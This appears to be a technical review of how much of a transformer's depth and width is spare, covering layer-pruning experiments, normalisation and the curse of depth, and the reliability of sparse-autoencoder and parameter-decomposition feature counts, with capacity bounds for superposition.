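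| Blocks removed, of 32 | Perplexity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.03 | 43.17 |
| 1 | 8.37 | 42.88 |
| 3 | 9.44 | 42.31 |
| 4 | 10.24 | 41.62 |
| 5 | 11.42 | 43.17 |

Removing five blocks leaves the MMLU score unchanged but raises perplexity by 42%, equivalent to a rise in loss of about 0.35. Gromov and colleagues also found that loss on web text rose steadily as they removed more blocks, though slowly after healing. Judged by loss, much less of these models is spare than the flat stretch on MMLU suggests.

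Men and colleagues also compared deleting blocks with two methods that make the whole network narrower. With a similar share of parameters removed, Llama-2-7B kept 69% to 73% of its average score after narrowing and 86% after deleting blocks. They infer that models have more redundancy in depth than in width. But one of the narrowing methods normally includes retraining, which they left out to keep the comparison equal, so the gap may partly reflect how much retraining each method needs.

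### What the later blocks do

A multiple-choice score depends only on which answer the model ranks highest, whereas the loss depends on the exact probabilities. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found a division of labour between early and late blocks that would explain why the two measures give different results. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 blocks, and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

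The relative size of the updates was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few blocks. Csordás and colleagues then skipped each block in turn and recorded how much the updates of all later blocks changed. These updates changed a great deal when the skipped block was in the first half and little when it was in the second, but the model's output changed about as much in both cases. The later blocks therefore seem to matter to the output but to work mostly independently of one another. Predictions read out from the stream at each depth also suggested this, because the ranking of likely next tokens began to settle around the middle.

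Harder problems did not use more of the network's depth, as the average depth of the influential blocks didn't increase with the difficulty of maths problems or the number of steps in a question. The researchers also trained linear maps from each depth of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each depth of the 14B model, and the best match was usually at the same relative depth. This suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more blocks. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports under-used depth in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and in versions trained for reasoning, but adds that the field still needs better-validated measures of depth use.

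If some depth goes unused, models that use less of their depth should tolerate the removal of more blocks. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) summarizes each model's effective depth in a single number and finds this correlation across eight models. The result is weaker when tolerance is measured as a share of the model's blocks, and the study calls it suggestive. Block Influence works better than the effective-depth number for choosing which blocks to remove.

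### Reasoning and long answers

Gromov and colleagues found that pruning Llama-2-70B by any amount lowered its scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, even though its MMLU score held up. More recent studies focus mainly on this difference.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed 25% of the blocks from several models and retrained the rest on answers written by the full model. Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly 90% of its performance on multiple-choice tasks but only 63% on tasks that require writing an answer. Retraining all the weights on GSM8K's training problems didn't fully restore scores on that benchmark. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, against 79.3% for the full model. Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, against 89.4%, and Mistral-7B reached only 11.3%, against 46.1%.

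A longer answer offers more chances for an error, which could explain part of this. If pruning gave each token a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake, a 200-token answer would avoid one about 82% of the time, and an 8,000-token answer almost never would. Pruning can also do harm without errors accumulating. Shrestha and colleagues gave the models sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer. Removing a single block from the middle of Llama substantially reduced accuracy. In Qwen, removing block 23 sharply increased unbalanced parentheses in computer code. Some blocks thus appear to carry specific skills that a general exam barely tests.

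The blocks that matter also differ between models. Removing some deep blocks from Llama or some early blocks from Qwen had little effect on these tasks. This doesn't fit a simple rule that the deepest blocks can be removed with little effect.

In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested models that reason at length before answering, with budgets from 512 to 8,192 tokens. The full models improved as the budget grew. Qwen3-8B hardly improved with two or three blocks removed, and removing just one badly affected s1.1-7B, a smaller reasoning model. The paper is inconsistent about how much removing one block harms Qwen3-8B. Its introduction describes a collapse on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, but its results section says the model largely keeps its ability to benefit from longer reasoning. The pruned models' reasoning often repeated the same step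 or kept casting doubt on a correct answer. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions helped, but the gap between the pruned and full models still widened as the budget grew.

This is compatible with the finding of Csordás and colleagues that blocks in the second half have almost no effect on later tokens, because their experiment kept the text fixed. When a model writes its own text, a late block that changes the next digit also changes everything the model reads afterwards.

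None of these studies retrained a pruned model on the scale of its original training. Shrestha and colleagues examined a public model that had lost half its blocks and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. After they fine-tuned it, it still kept only 49% of the original GSM8K performance. They treat this result as suggestive because the model differs from theirs in several other ways.

### Layer normalisation and the curse of depth

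The deep blocks may change the stream so little because of how models normalise it. In most current language models, each sublayer rescales its input to a standard size, an arrangement known as Pre-LN. The sublayer then adds its output to the stream without rescaling it, so the stream tends to grow with depth.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation of the problem. If every block writes a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction, the squared lengths add up on average, so the stream has a length of about √i after i blocks. The next block also writes a vector of length 1, so its update relative to the stream is about 1/√i. This is 0.5 after 4 blocks and 0.125 after 64. Block Influence falls from about 0.11 to 0.008, even though both blocks write the same amount. A low score deep in the model can therefore come from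 the size of the stream alone.

Training could compensate by giving later blocks larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that most training penalises large weights. The stream's growth also affects learning, because normalisation divides any change in the stream by the stream's standard deviation, σ, before the sublayer acts on it. As σ grows, the sublayer's output becomes less sensitive to its input, and the block gets closer to passing the stream through unchanged.

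In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that deep blocks are dispensable because the variance of the residual stream grows with depth. They state in the abstract that this growth is exponential, but they prove only that it is at least linear and at most exponential. Their conclusion that very deep blocks do almost nothing follows only if the growth is close to exponential.

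Sun and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive. They removed one block at a time from Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-7B and Llama-2-13B, and found that removing many of the blocks after the 18th had little effect on MMLU scores. In BERT-Large, an older model that normalises the stream after each addition (Post-LN), the early blocks were dispensable instead. BERT differs from the others in many respects, so they also trained two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalised the stream, and saw the same reversal. The placement of normalisation determined whether the early or late blocks were dispensable, even though the blocks were the same size. This is strong evidence that whether a block can be removed doesn't depend only on how many parameters its task requires.

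The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the normalised input of block i by √i. In the 130-million-parameter model, it cut the variance at the last block from about 175 to 25, and removing deep blocks then did more harm. Perplexity fell from 17.02 to 15.71 in a model with 1 billion parameters, and loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50 in one with 7 billion. The change adds no parameters, so improvements this large suggest that there was useful work for the deep blocks to do.

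Lower loss does not prove that the deep blocks caused the improvement. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested LayerNorm Scaling in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and found no increase in the use of depth on three diagnostics. The method seemed to concentrate computation in earlier blocks instead. Models that gained blocks gradually during training did make more use of their depth.

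The effect of making a model deeper is also unclear. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained models of equal width with 12 to 32 blocks, and the deeper ones used their blocks less effectively. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tested models with up to 512 blocks. Standard Pre-LN models kept improving up to 256 blocks and were worse at 512, while models with LayerNorm Scaling began to do worse beyond 96. So the deep blocks in Pre-LN models of ordinary depth may be inefficient, but adding more blocks can still lower the loss.

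### Backup between blocks

A block can also be dispensable because other blocks make up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) showed that when researchers disabled one attention sublayer, another changed its output to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same behaviour after single attention heads were removed from models of various families and sizes. The repair was incomplete and varied widely between prompts. Part of it came from the final normalisation, which rescales what remains in the residual stream.

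Neighbouring blocks interact even when no block has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates of adjacent blocks on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the updates pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. When the researchers doubled one block's update, the next block opposed it more strongly. When they cancelled the update, the next block sometimes added part of it back. As they note, this may be a separate repair mechanism. Cancelling an update is also far from normal operation.

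This kind of correction can make the similarity measures misleading. Suppose the stream has length 10, one block adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to it, and the next block removes that vector. Each block turns the stream by about 17 degrees, so both look active, but the angle across the pair is zero because the stream ends up unchanged. Comparing the stream across longer runs of blocks, as Gromov and colleagues do, can therefore find redundancy that single-block scores miss.

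If two blocks can each supply the same information, removing either one does no harm because the other serves as a backup, but removing both may be disastrous. Adding up the harm from single deletions therefore doesn't give the harm from removing several blocks together.

Many similar blocks could also be useful together. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that loss in language models falls in inverse proportion to depth, and suggests that similar blocks average out one another's errors. If 40 blocks contribute equally to the average and the error is inversely proportional to their number, removing one block raises the error by 2.6%, while removing 20 doubles it. Testing blocks by removing one at a time would then make each look dispensable, even though the model needs most of them.

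### Dispensable or too large

The objection to the removal test is that a dispensable block may be badly trained or backed up by other blocks, rather than too large for its task. Better training might make the same block useful without changing its size.

Those who rely on the test can reply that the cause doesn't matter to someone who wants to shrink a finished model. If removing the block does little damage, its parameters are spare in that model, and a different training run would produce a different model. Researchers can also test for backup by deleting several blocks together, as Gromov and colleagues did, or by measuring the remaining blocks again after each deletion. Healing then removes at least some of the damage that comes only from unfamiliar inputs.

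This reply works for compression, as long as the tests include the tasks the model will be used for. It is much weaker as advice on how large to make a block in a new model, because the normalisation experiments show that training choices can change which blocks are dispensable.

If removing a block does little harm, that is evidence that it has parameters to spare, but great harm is not evidence that it has too few. Shrestha and colleagues generally excluded the first block because removing it gave such poor results, yet that block might work just as well at half its width. Deleting whole blocks also cannot separate the spare parts of a block from the useful ones. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that removing attention heads that attend mostly to the marker at the start of the text causes almost no loss of accuracy, and that these heads are most common in the deeper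 blocks.

### The removal profile beside the feature profile

In most of the Pre-LN models tested on general knowledge, the dispensable blocks are in the second half, but the last block is not one of them. This broadly fits the feature profile, in which the effective feature count and the intrinsic dimension both peak in the first half or the middle of the network. Because the profiles come from models that differ in depth and training, a match in their general shape is weak evidence that they measure the same thing.

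The comparison is most direct for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, but the pattern there is less clear. Some deep blocks of Llama-3.1-8B are nearly dispensable, yet errors in an autoencoder's reconstruction of the stream harm performance more late in the model than early on. These results are compatible because deleting a block removes only one update, while an imperfect reconstruction damages what all the earlier blocks wrote. A block can therefore be dispensable even when the stream at that point carries a lot of information the model needs.

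Csordás and colleagues suggest that the width of the residual stream may be an important bottleneck. If the later blocks work independently of one another, the stream must hold all the information they use at the same time. The blocks in the second half of a model could then have more parameters than they need, while the stream that connects them has too few dimensions.

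## Whether the counts describe the network or the measuring tool

If the residual stream has too few dimensions while the later blocks have more parameters than they need, counts of features and mechanisms should differ between blocks. But every count comes from a tool that researchers train, and they choose its dictionary size, penalty and cut-off. A difference between two blocks is weak evidence that the blocks themselves differ if changing these settings could produce an equally large one.

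Errors in the counts matter here only if they affect some blocks more than others. A tool that reported twice the true number of features in every block would still rank the blocks correctly.

### Larger dictionaries find more features

The clearest figures on dictionary size come from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. Subtracting the latents that stayed dead over a sample of 10 million tokens gives the number alive:

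| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Latents alive (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The count rises more than elevenfold across the three rows, even though the model and the layer are the same. Templeton and colleagues expect better training to revive some of the dead latents, so the growing share of them may not mean that the layer was running out of features.

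In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The average live latent therefore fired at most about once every 3,400 tokens in the smallest dictionary and once every 39,000 in the largest. The extra latents in the larger dictionaries are probably much more specific.

One possible explanation is that the larger dictionaries found rare features that the smaller ones had no room for. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary has to be before it contains a latent for it. If this explanation is right, the extra features are real, and a dictionary of a given size misses those below a certain frequency.

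The other explanation is feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace one broad one. Suppose a layer has ten features for the type of word and ten for the topic of the text, all at right angles. Every token activates one of each with a strength of 1. An SAE with 20 latents rebuilds each token from two of them, with a total activation of 2. An SAE with 100 latents can have one for every combination, such as "verb in a text about chemistry". A single latent along the sum of the two directions rebuilds the token with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both the number of active latents and their total activation fall, so training favours the combinations.

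The count has gone from 20 to 100, although the network represents nothing new. If the layer has 20 dimensions, the entropy-based measure would rise from 1 effective feature per dimension to 5, even though there is no superposition. In the extreme, an SAE could have one latent for every token in its training data.

Bereska and colleagues' count levelled off on their small bit task once the sparsity penalty was strong enough. But a strong penalty may not prevent inflated counts in general, because the penalty itself can reward splitting. The inflation would also be greater in a block that mixes word types and topics freely than in one whose features occur in only a few combinations, because there is more to split.

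### Seeds, unexplained error and near-random directions

SAE training starts from random weights, so a different random seed can produce a different dictionary for the same activations. Shi and colleagues list this instability among the documented failures of feature-recovery methods. Two dictionaries can contain different directions and still have the same number of living latents, so seed dependence doesn't necessarily make the count unreliable. But a single training run gives a count without a margin of error. If a layer's count varied by 20% between seeds, a 10% difference between two layers could come from the seeds alone.

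SAEs also leave part of the activations unexplained, up to 35% of the variance in Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions. The missing part could contain more features, structure that doesn't follow straight directions, or noise, and none of it is counted. Feature counts from the SAEs in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* would therefore describe nearly all of layer 0 but only about half of layer 22.

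Explained variance is also a poor guide to how much the unexplained part matters. The autoencoders in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) left 21% of the variance unexplained in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. Replacing the activations with the reconstruction raised the loss by 1.48 in Gemma but only by 0.35 in Llama.

Korznikov and co-authors (2026) raise a more basic doubt with a control in which they trained SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. According to Shi and colleagues, these SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, such as whether a written description of a latent predicts when it is active.

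Random directions contain no information about the network. But a dictionary has many more directions than the layer has dimensions, so an SAE can presumably rebuild much of the activations from whatever directions it has, as long as it learns when to switch each one on. The result shows that good scores are weak evidence that a fully trained SAE's directions are right, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

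The same control could test a profile of effective counts across layers. If near-random SAEs gave a similar profile, it could come from general statistics of the activations, such as how evenly the variance is spread over the dimensions. The profile would then not be evidence that some layers have more features than others.

### The capacity test for parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition does much better when researchers enlarge the dictionary. The method splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes another. A second network gives each subcomponent a causal importance on every token, a score from 0 to 1 for how far the model needs it there. Training penalises high scores, so that few subcomponents count as needed on any one token. In their main run, Bushnaq and colleagues made 38,912 subcomponents available for their four-block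 model, divided equally among the blocks. They then repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many.

The number of latents that activated at least once per million tokens stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000 in all four runs, and sparsity and reconstruction quality hardly changed. In transcoders trained for comparison on the MLP sublayers, with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, the number of live latents rose almost in proportion to dictionary size. A further check indicated that these transcoders were splitting features, not finding new ones.

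Even the smallest run had nearly three times as many subcomponents available as it used, so the test shows that the method leaves spare capacity unused. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same behaviour in every model they have decomposed, including toy models whose true mechanisms they knew.

The explanation is the test for whether a subcomponent is unimportant. If a subcomponent's importance on a token is g, training may multiply it by any number from g to 1, called a mask. A subcomponent with importance 1 therefore stays fully on, while one with importance 0 may be on, off or anything in between, and the model's output should stay nearly the same in every case. Training draws some masks at random and uses an adversarial optimiser to find others that damage the output as much as possible.

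Suppose a decomposition splits one mechanism into ten copies. Each copy produces the mechanism's full output and counts as important on a tenth of the inputs. The output is correct when only the important copy is switched on, but the masks can also switch on the other nine, which makes it ten times too large. A remainder term that keeps the parts summing to the original weights could cancel the excess, but the masks can switch that term off too.

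If each copy instead produces a tenth of the output, the model needs all ten on every relevant input, and the penalty on importance is ten times as high. A single subcomponent is penalized less in both cases. An SAE has no comparable test, because an inactive latent adds nothing to the reconstruction, whatever its direction.

This protection depends on how good the masks are. After 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, the decomposed model's predictions differed from the original's by a KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) of 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, compared with 67 when all the decomposed weights were zero. The trained decomposition therefore only partly satisfies the condition that should rule out splitting. The flat count is better evidence than the theoretical argument because it shows what happened in practice.

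### Thresholds and penalties

The normal-capacity run in this test is the same as the main run, but the test's count is 6,500 to 7,000 living subcomponents, while Bushnaq and colleagues report 9,972 for the main run. The two counts use different definitions of "alive", but that doesn't explain the gap. Each of the 9,972 subcomponents has a mean importance above one in a million. Since importance never exceeds 1, each must be active on more than one token in a million on average. All 9,972 should therefore pass the capacity test's threshold, and the test's count should be at least 9,972.

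The capacity test may have given a lower count because it ignored very small importances, but this is only a guess. Bushnaq and colleagues ignore them elsewhere, using a cut-off of 0.1, which removes what they regard as noise and raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

The gap matters for comparisons between blocks. The 9,972 subcomponents consist of 3,709 in block 0, 848 in block 1, 1,943 in block 2 and 3,472 in block 3. The lower figure leaves out about 3,000 to 3,500, more than blocks 1 and 2 have together. The ranking would stay the same if the stricter count removed the same share from every block, but block 0 could fall below block 2 if most of the missing subcomponents came from it. The chart of the capacity test gives only one total per run, so it doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

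The penalties can also change the count. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the strength of the importance penalty as one of the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model badly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once.

They add a second penalty that favours subcomponents with narrower uses. For a subcomponent that is fully important on s tokens in a batch, it is proportional to

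s · log₂(1 + s)

In a batch of 32,768 tokens, the size they used, a subcomponent needed on half the tokens incurs a penalty of 16,384 × 14, or about 229,000. Two subcomponents, each needed on a quarter of the tokens, incur a combined penalty of 2 × 8,192 × 13, or about 213,000. Using two subcomponents lowers the total penalty by 7%, so training will separate two unrelated uses if the masks allow it.

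Without the second penalty, a decomposition can merge separate mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy network that fits 64 small circuits into layers of 21 neurons. The circuits form groups of eight that share neurons, and the sum of the eight matrices in a group has rank one. Without the penalty, nothing in training separates them, and the count could be 8 when the true number is 64.

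Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that their form of the penalty is the best one, and a count that stays flat as capacity grows could still be higher or lower under a different penalty. In some decompositions, they also saw signs that single subcomponents were serving two unrelated computations, so a count of subcomponents may be too low as well as too high.

On a single prompt, the number of subcomponents the model appears to use depends even more on the choice of masks. In "The princess lost her crown", the model predicts "her" after "lost". Six subcomponents are enough for this prediction if all the others are off. A search with random masks kept 14, and one with adversarial masks kept 150, although the adversarial search also used a weaker sparsity penalty. With only the six protected, adversarial masks reduced the probability of "her" from 0.895 to less than 0.0005.

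### The same feature at several layers

A further problem is that counts in the residual stream include features from earlier blocks, because each block adds to the stream without clearing it. Suppose 5,000 features enter a block that adds 1,000 more, and the next block adds 200. The stream then holds 6,000 features after the first block and 6,200 after the second, so the second block has the higher count even though it added fewer features.

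Lawson and colleagues studied how often features recur across layers by training a single SAE on the residual stream after all the blocks, so that each latent stands for the same direction at every depth. Over 10 million tokens, individual latents were likely to be active at several layers. On any one token, however, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied between tokens. The variance in depth was about a hundred times as large for the pooled tokens as for a single token. Lawson and colleagues had expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on.

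Part of the reason may be that the SAE allowed only 32 active latents at a time. A feature that remains in the stream can drop out of those 32 when others become stronger. Features might also change direction with depth, but the results were similar when Lawson and colleagues first aligned the layers with linear transformations. Separate counts for each layer also pool many tokens, so they probably include many of the same features more than once. This repetition may be worse in larger models, where latents were active at more layers.

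One remedy is to remove what a later layer carries over from an earlier one before looking for features. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) to predict the activations at one layer from those at an earlier layer. They subtracted the prediction and trained an SAE only on the remainder. They did this for layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B and also tested Gemma-2-9B.

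The directions in the resulting dictionaries overlapped less. With 80 active latents in Pythia, the average cosine between a direction and its closest match was 0.189, compared with 0.222 for ordinary SAEs. The new SAEs explained less of the original variance (78% to 86%, compared with 82% to 90%). Yet when reconstructions replaced the unmodified model's activations at all four layers, the new SAEs kept the loss closer to the original at every sparsity level tested. This suggests that ordinary SAEs use part of their dictionary for inherited information that matters less for the predictions.

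Poduval and colleagues designed the method for changing several layers at once, and all their dictionaries had 65,536 latents, so their results don't count the new features in each block. An effective count on the remainders would come closer to that, but it would still have errors. The affine map removes anything new that a block computes as a linear function of the earlier stream, but it doesn't remove inherited information that has changed nonlinearly. With layers six apart, each remainder also combines the work of six blocks.

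### Computation spread over several blocks

Counting features in each block's output instead of the residual stream avoids inherited features, but it is complicated by cross-layer superposition, in which several layers together represent a feature that no single layer represents clearly. Suppose two blocks each write a feature with a strength of 0.04. An SAE with a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.1 drops any feature weaker than 0.05, so it misses the feature in both outputs but finds it in the stream, where the combined strength is 0.08. If each block wrote the feature with a strength of 0.2, the SAE would find it in both outputs and count it twice. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because it should reduce the problem of cross-layer superposition, but the stream doesn't show which block wrote each feature.

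Parameter decomposition has a similar difficulty, because each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix. In the princess example, one pathway carries the information that the subject is female. It consists of two subcomponents in the MLP of block 0 and two in the attention sublayer of block 3. Counting subcomponents therefore gives four items in two blocks for what one could reasonably call a single mechanism.

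Bushnaq and colleagues' method groups subcomponents into larger components only if they tend to be important at the same token position. In this example, three of the four subcomponents act at "princess" and the last at "lost", so the method has no direct way to group all four. The researchers also didn't tune the setting for group size very carefully, so a count of groups is less certain than a count of subcomponents.

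Backup between blocks also complicates the counts. If two mechanisms in different blocks can replace each other, the masks can remove both at once, so training has to mark at least one as important. This is an advantage over deleting one block at a time. But training could mark either one, and the choice would change which block's count includes a mechanism.

### Activation scales that differ with depth

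The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, as Lawson and colleagues confirmed in the models they studied. If the SAE sparsity penalty is the same at every layer, this growth alone can change the feature count. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the SAE drops a feature with a strength of 0.02 in an early layer. If the norm is four times as large in a later layer and the feature grows in proportion, its strength is 0.08 and the SAE keeps it.

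Most researchers rescale the activations. Templeton and colleagues make their average squared length equal the number of dimensions, and Poduval and colleagues divide each remainder by its typical size. Lawson and colleagues standardise the activations and measure error as a share of the variance. With plain squared error, their shared SAE would have mainly fit the layers with the largest activations.

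Rescaling doesn't help if a few directions dominate a layer. If a single direction accounts for 99% of the squared length, setting the total length to 1 leaves everything else with a length of 0.1. The penalty then removes more of the weaker features in that layer than in a layer where the length is spread evenly.

Parameter decomposition mostly avoids this problem because it applies the same standard to subcomponents in all blocks, their effect on the model's output. But its counts are not independent of the removal test. If the output hardly depends on a block, few of the block's subcomponents need to be important, however much it computes. So if a block has a low mechanism count and removing it changes the output little, the agreement between the two results is weaker confirmation than it seems.

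### Interference weights

Superposition also makes it harder to count mechanisms in the weights. Suppose a matrix M reads n features along directions vᵢ of length 1 and should write the vector uᵢ when feature i is active:

M = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ

If only feature j is active, with a strength of 1, the output is

Mvⱼ = uⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (vᵢ·vⱼ)uᵢ

The first term is the intended output. The numbers vᵢ·vⱼ in the sum are interference weights, which connect feature j to other outputs only because the directions overlap.

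Five features arranged as a regular pentagon in a plane have 25 connections to their five outputs. Five of these are intended and have a weight of 1. Of the other 20, ten have a weight of 0.309 and ten have a weight of −0.809. Counting every nonzero connection gives 25, counting those with an absolute weight above 0.5 gives 15, and only a cut-off above 0.809 gives the correct count of 5.

Interference weights are smaller in a wide layer, but there are many more of them. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.036. With 10,000 features there would be about 100 million interference weights, and a weak but useful connection of 0.03 would look no different from them.

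Interference can enter parameter decomposition's counts through the adversarial masks, even though the method doesn't count connections one by one. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add an error of 0.001 with a random sign. The errors mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about 0.1. If an optimiser switches off all the circuits with negative errors, the rest add up to about 5. To withstand such masks, a decomposition would have to mark many inactive circuits as important, and the count would then include interference.

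For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the optimiser use the same masks on a whole batch of text, so that it exploits errors that recur across inputs. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how robust a decomposition should be. With weak masks, the count can miss mechanisms the model uses, and with very strong ones it can include noise. Interference grows as features become more crowded, so the counts are likely to be least certain in the blocks with the most superposition.

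### Controls for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of SAE counts would hold the quality of the reconstruction constant instead of the number of active latents. Researchers could add active latents at each layer until replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions raises the loss by the same amount at every layer. They should also report explained variance, because some layers may be more sensitive to errors than others. They would repeat the count with several dictionary sizes. Even if the count keeps growing with dictionary size, the ranking of the blocks could still be meaningful if the order is the same at every size.

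The most useful addition for parameter decomposition would be a capacity test that counts each block separately, repeated with different cut-offs and penalties. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained five decompositions that differ from the main one only in random seed. Counting the living subcomponents in each block of those runs would show how much the difference between 848 and 3,709 depends on the seed. Because the larger count is more than four times the smaller, the difference could remain even if the counts vary a good deal.

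Both methods need baselines. SAEs with near-random directions would show how much of a profile appears without learned features, and a network with random weights would show how much appears without training the network. To test whether a count ranks blocks correctly, researchers could also build a deep network with a known number of features and mechanisms in each block, some carried forward and others spread over several blocks.

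## How many features and computations a block can hold

Even with an accurate count of a block's features, we would need to know how many it could hold to judge how full it is. Storing features and computing new ones have separate theoretical limits. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number of unrelated computations it can perform grows only about as fast as its number of weights.

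### Reading every combination with one linear map

Suppose a layer has m dimensions and n features, of which at most k are active at once, each with a value between −1 and 1. Feature j has the direction aⱼ, so the activations are h = Σⱼ xⱼaⱼ. A linear readout estimates feature i with a fixed probe vector bᵢ:

bᵢ·h = (bᵢ·aᵢ)xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (bᵢ·aⱼ)xⱼ

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how large the width m must be to keep every estimate within ε of the true value, whichever k features are active. They proved that a width proportional to k² log n is enough, and that every arrangement needs at least about (k²/log k) log(n/k). The constants depend on ε, and the lower bound requires n to be larger than 5k³/ε².

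A width of this order is enough because it can keep every overlap bᵢ·aⱼ below ε/k, so k active features can't add up to an error above ε. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by 1/√m, so an overlap of ε/k takes about k²/ε² dimensions. The factor of log n is needed because some of the many pairs overlap more than is typical.

The proof of the lower bound on the width starts from the n × n matrix of all the numbers bᵢ·aⱼ, which has rank at most m. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1. If some row had 2k other entries larger than ε/k in size, at least k of them would have the same sign, and an input with those k features active would push the error above ε. Each row therefore has fewer than 2k such entries. Alon proved that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and entries smaller than ε/k in size everywhere else has rank at least roughly k² log n / log k. Garg and colleagues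 extend this to matrices with a few larger entries. Since the rank can't exceed m, the width must be at least roughly that large.

Sparse optimisation needs far fewer dimensions than fixed probes. It searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activations. If the feature directions are suitable, as random ones usually are, it recovers every combination of k active features out of n exactly at a width proportional to k log(n/k), which grows almost linearly with the number of active features.

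### A worked example

For directions with random entries of ±1/√m, the proof by Garg and colleagues gives an explicit constant. All overlaps stay below ε/k with probability at least 1 − δ if

m = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln n + ln(1/δ))

If one combination of features is fixed before the directions are drawn, a similar calculation gives m = (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ). The table uses ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. Its last column is 4k ln(n/k), where the constant 4 is only illustrative.

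| Features (n) | Active at once (k) | Linear, every combination | Linear, one given combination | Sparse optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 25,800 | 1,530 | 460 |
| 1 million | 20 | 103,000 | 3,060 | 870 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 36,800 | 2,080 | 740 |

In the third column, doubling the number of active features quadruples the width, while multiplying the total number of features by a thousand increases it by only 43%. The width needed for storage therefore depends much more on how many features are active at once than on the total number.

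The required width grows quadratically with k because the readout must work on every combination of features, including those in which all the interference has the same sign. In a typical combination, the signs vary and much of the interference cancels, so the width has to grow only in proportion to k. A language model presumably needs to do well only on the combinations found in ordinary text. But features in real text are correlated, so some combinations in which the interference adds up could be common.

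It is also unclear which decoder best describes a block. A neuron applies a linear map, a bias and a nonlinear function. Garg and colleagues show that for yes-or-no features, the lower bound still holds with the bias and nonlinear function included. A single neuron can't carry out the search that sparse optimisation requires, though several blocks might approximate it.

The difficulty is in reading the information with the simple operations available to the next layer, not in storing it. Specifying which 10 of a million features are active takes about 178 bits, and a residual stream of 768 numbers with 256 distinguishable levels each can hold 6,144 bits.

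Garg and colleagues also constructed an arrangement in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel, yet one linear map can still read every feature. This works because each feature's probe is nearly at right angles to the other features' directions. The arrangement would look far too crowded under the toy models' capacity formula, which compares feature directions only with each other. However, it needs long vectors. If all directions and probes have length 1 and the error is small, each probe must point almost along its own feature's direction, so different features' directions must be nearly at right angles.

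### Computing with shared neurons

A block also has to compute new features from the ones it reads. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each input feature. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network that gave each feature its own neurons would need two per feature. When the features were sparse, the trained network shared neurons between them. In one arrangement Shi and colleagues describe, a feature wrongly activates an unrelated output, a second neuron pushes that output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

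Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed networks for a larger task, computing the AND of every pair of n yes-or-no features. The AND of a pair is 1 only if both features are active. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it stays off when only one of its features is active and outputs 1 when two are. To read the AND of features 3 and 8, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. If both features are active, all of these neurons fire. If features 3 and 5 are active instead, only the few that are also connected to feature 5 fire, and the average stays low.

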